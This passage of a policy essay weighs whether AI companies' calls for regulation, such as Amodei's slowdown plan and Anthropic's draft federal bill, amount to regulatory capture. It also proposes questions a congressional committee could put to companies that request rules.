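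The administration has also acted, although Trump calls the slowdown a hoax. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also think the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current approach to new models law. A company that says any federal check will let China win the AI race therefore now disagrees with the White House too.

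### When companies ask for rules

Critics of Amodei's proposals suspect the opposite of what critics of OpenAI's letter suspected in 2024. Sacks, for example, called the slowdown plan regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable in general because, as Askell and colleagues point out, companies often have a common interest that conflicts with everyone else's. A price war hurts every company in it and helps their customers, which is why the law forbids companies to agree on prices. A slowdown could similarly help AI companies at everyone else's expense if they used it to protect their profits.

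To make the charge stick, a critic has to say whom the rule would shut out. Compliance costs are an unlikely way to do it here, because they are small beside the cost of a training run. Three other features of a rule deserve more suspicion:

- **Approval.** An agency that must approve every release may deal more quickly with companies it already knows.
- **Recall.** A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model would effectively ban open weights, which would help companies that sell closed models, including Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes China and open-source AI as the fault line between Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.
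- **Waiting periods.** If every developer has to wait 90 days each time its own models improve significantly, the companies stay in roughly the same order, which suits the leader. If only the developer with the strongest model has to wait, the others catch up.

Critics can find more to object to in Anthropic's own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the confidential text, which Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws, and developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment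 didn't depend on the results.

Under that rule, a model likely to kill 40 people and cause $900 million in damage could stay on sale. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that the company seems to have put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Anthropic answered that the draft contains sensible policies it has recommended to lawmakers since June.

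Hashim's criticism is good, but it doesn't support Sacks. A weak federal law that replaces stronger state laws helps every frontier developer, including Anthropic's competitors, and does little to keep out new ones. The November plan is much stricter than the draft, and its wait before using new models would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The company's refusal to serve Chinese-owned customers supports this claim better than its short voluntary wait does.

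Chinese critics think the plan would shut out their country. The Global Times, for example, argued that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who want to race are not really in conflict. The critics have a point about one part of the plan, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its developers short of chips. In terms of the payoff table, chip controls reduce what the United States risks by being careful alone, but they give China less reason to trust the United States. American officials could offer to relax some controls in return for limits that inspectors can verify, though that would be hard to reverse once the chips had arrived.

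Amodei openly defends wanting the lead, replying that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Chinese critics are therefore right that the plan would preserve an American advantage. That doesn't mean China should reject limits on dangerous research, because Chinese people would also suffer if a developer lost control of its AI.

A company may also ask for rules because it reasonably doesn't want to be the only one paying for safeguards. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which in 2018 asked for a law requiring companies to reduce the risks of facial recognition.

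The five questions for companies that resist a rule need only small changes for companies that request one. A committee can ask what the company will do if the bill fails. If the company says it will have to race, it is predicting its own conduct, and competition excuses it only from steps it cannot sensibly take alone. The committee can then ask which requirements would increase the company's spending. If none would, the request is not evidence of public spirit, though the rule may still be good.

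The third question is whether the company would support a stricter bill that left state laws alone. Anthropic can answer this directly, because its October draft would have overridden some state laws and the three bills in Congress would not. The committee should also ask what evidence would persuade the company to withdraw its request, such as a sharp fall in the American lead.

Finally, the committee should ask the company which competitors could not comply, and what the company has done in the past year to help or hinder them. If the company names a competitor, the committee should call that competitor as its next witness.
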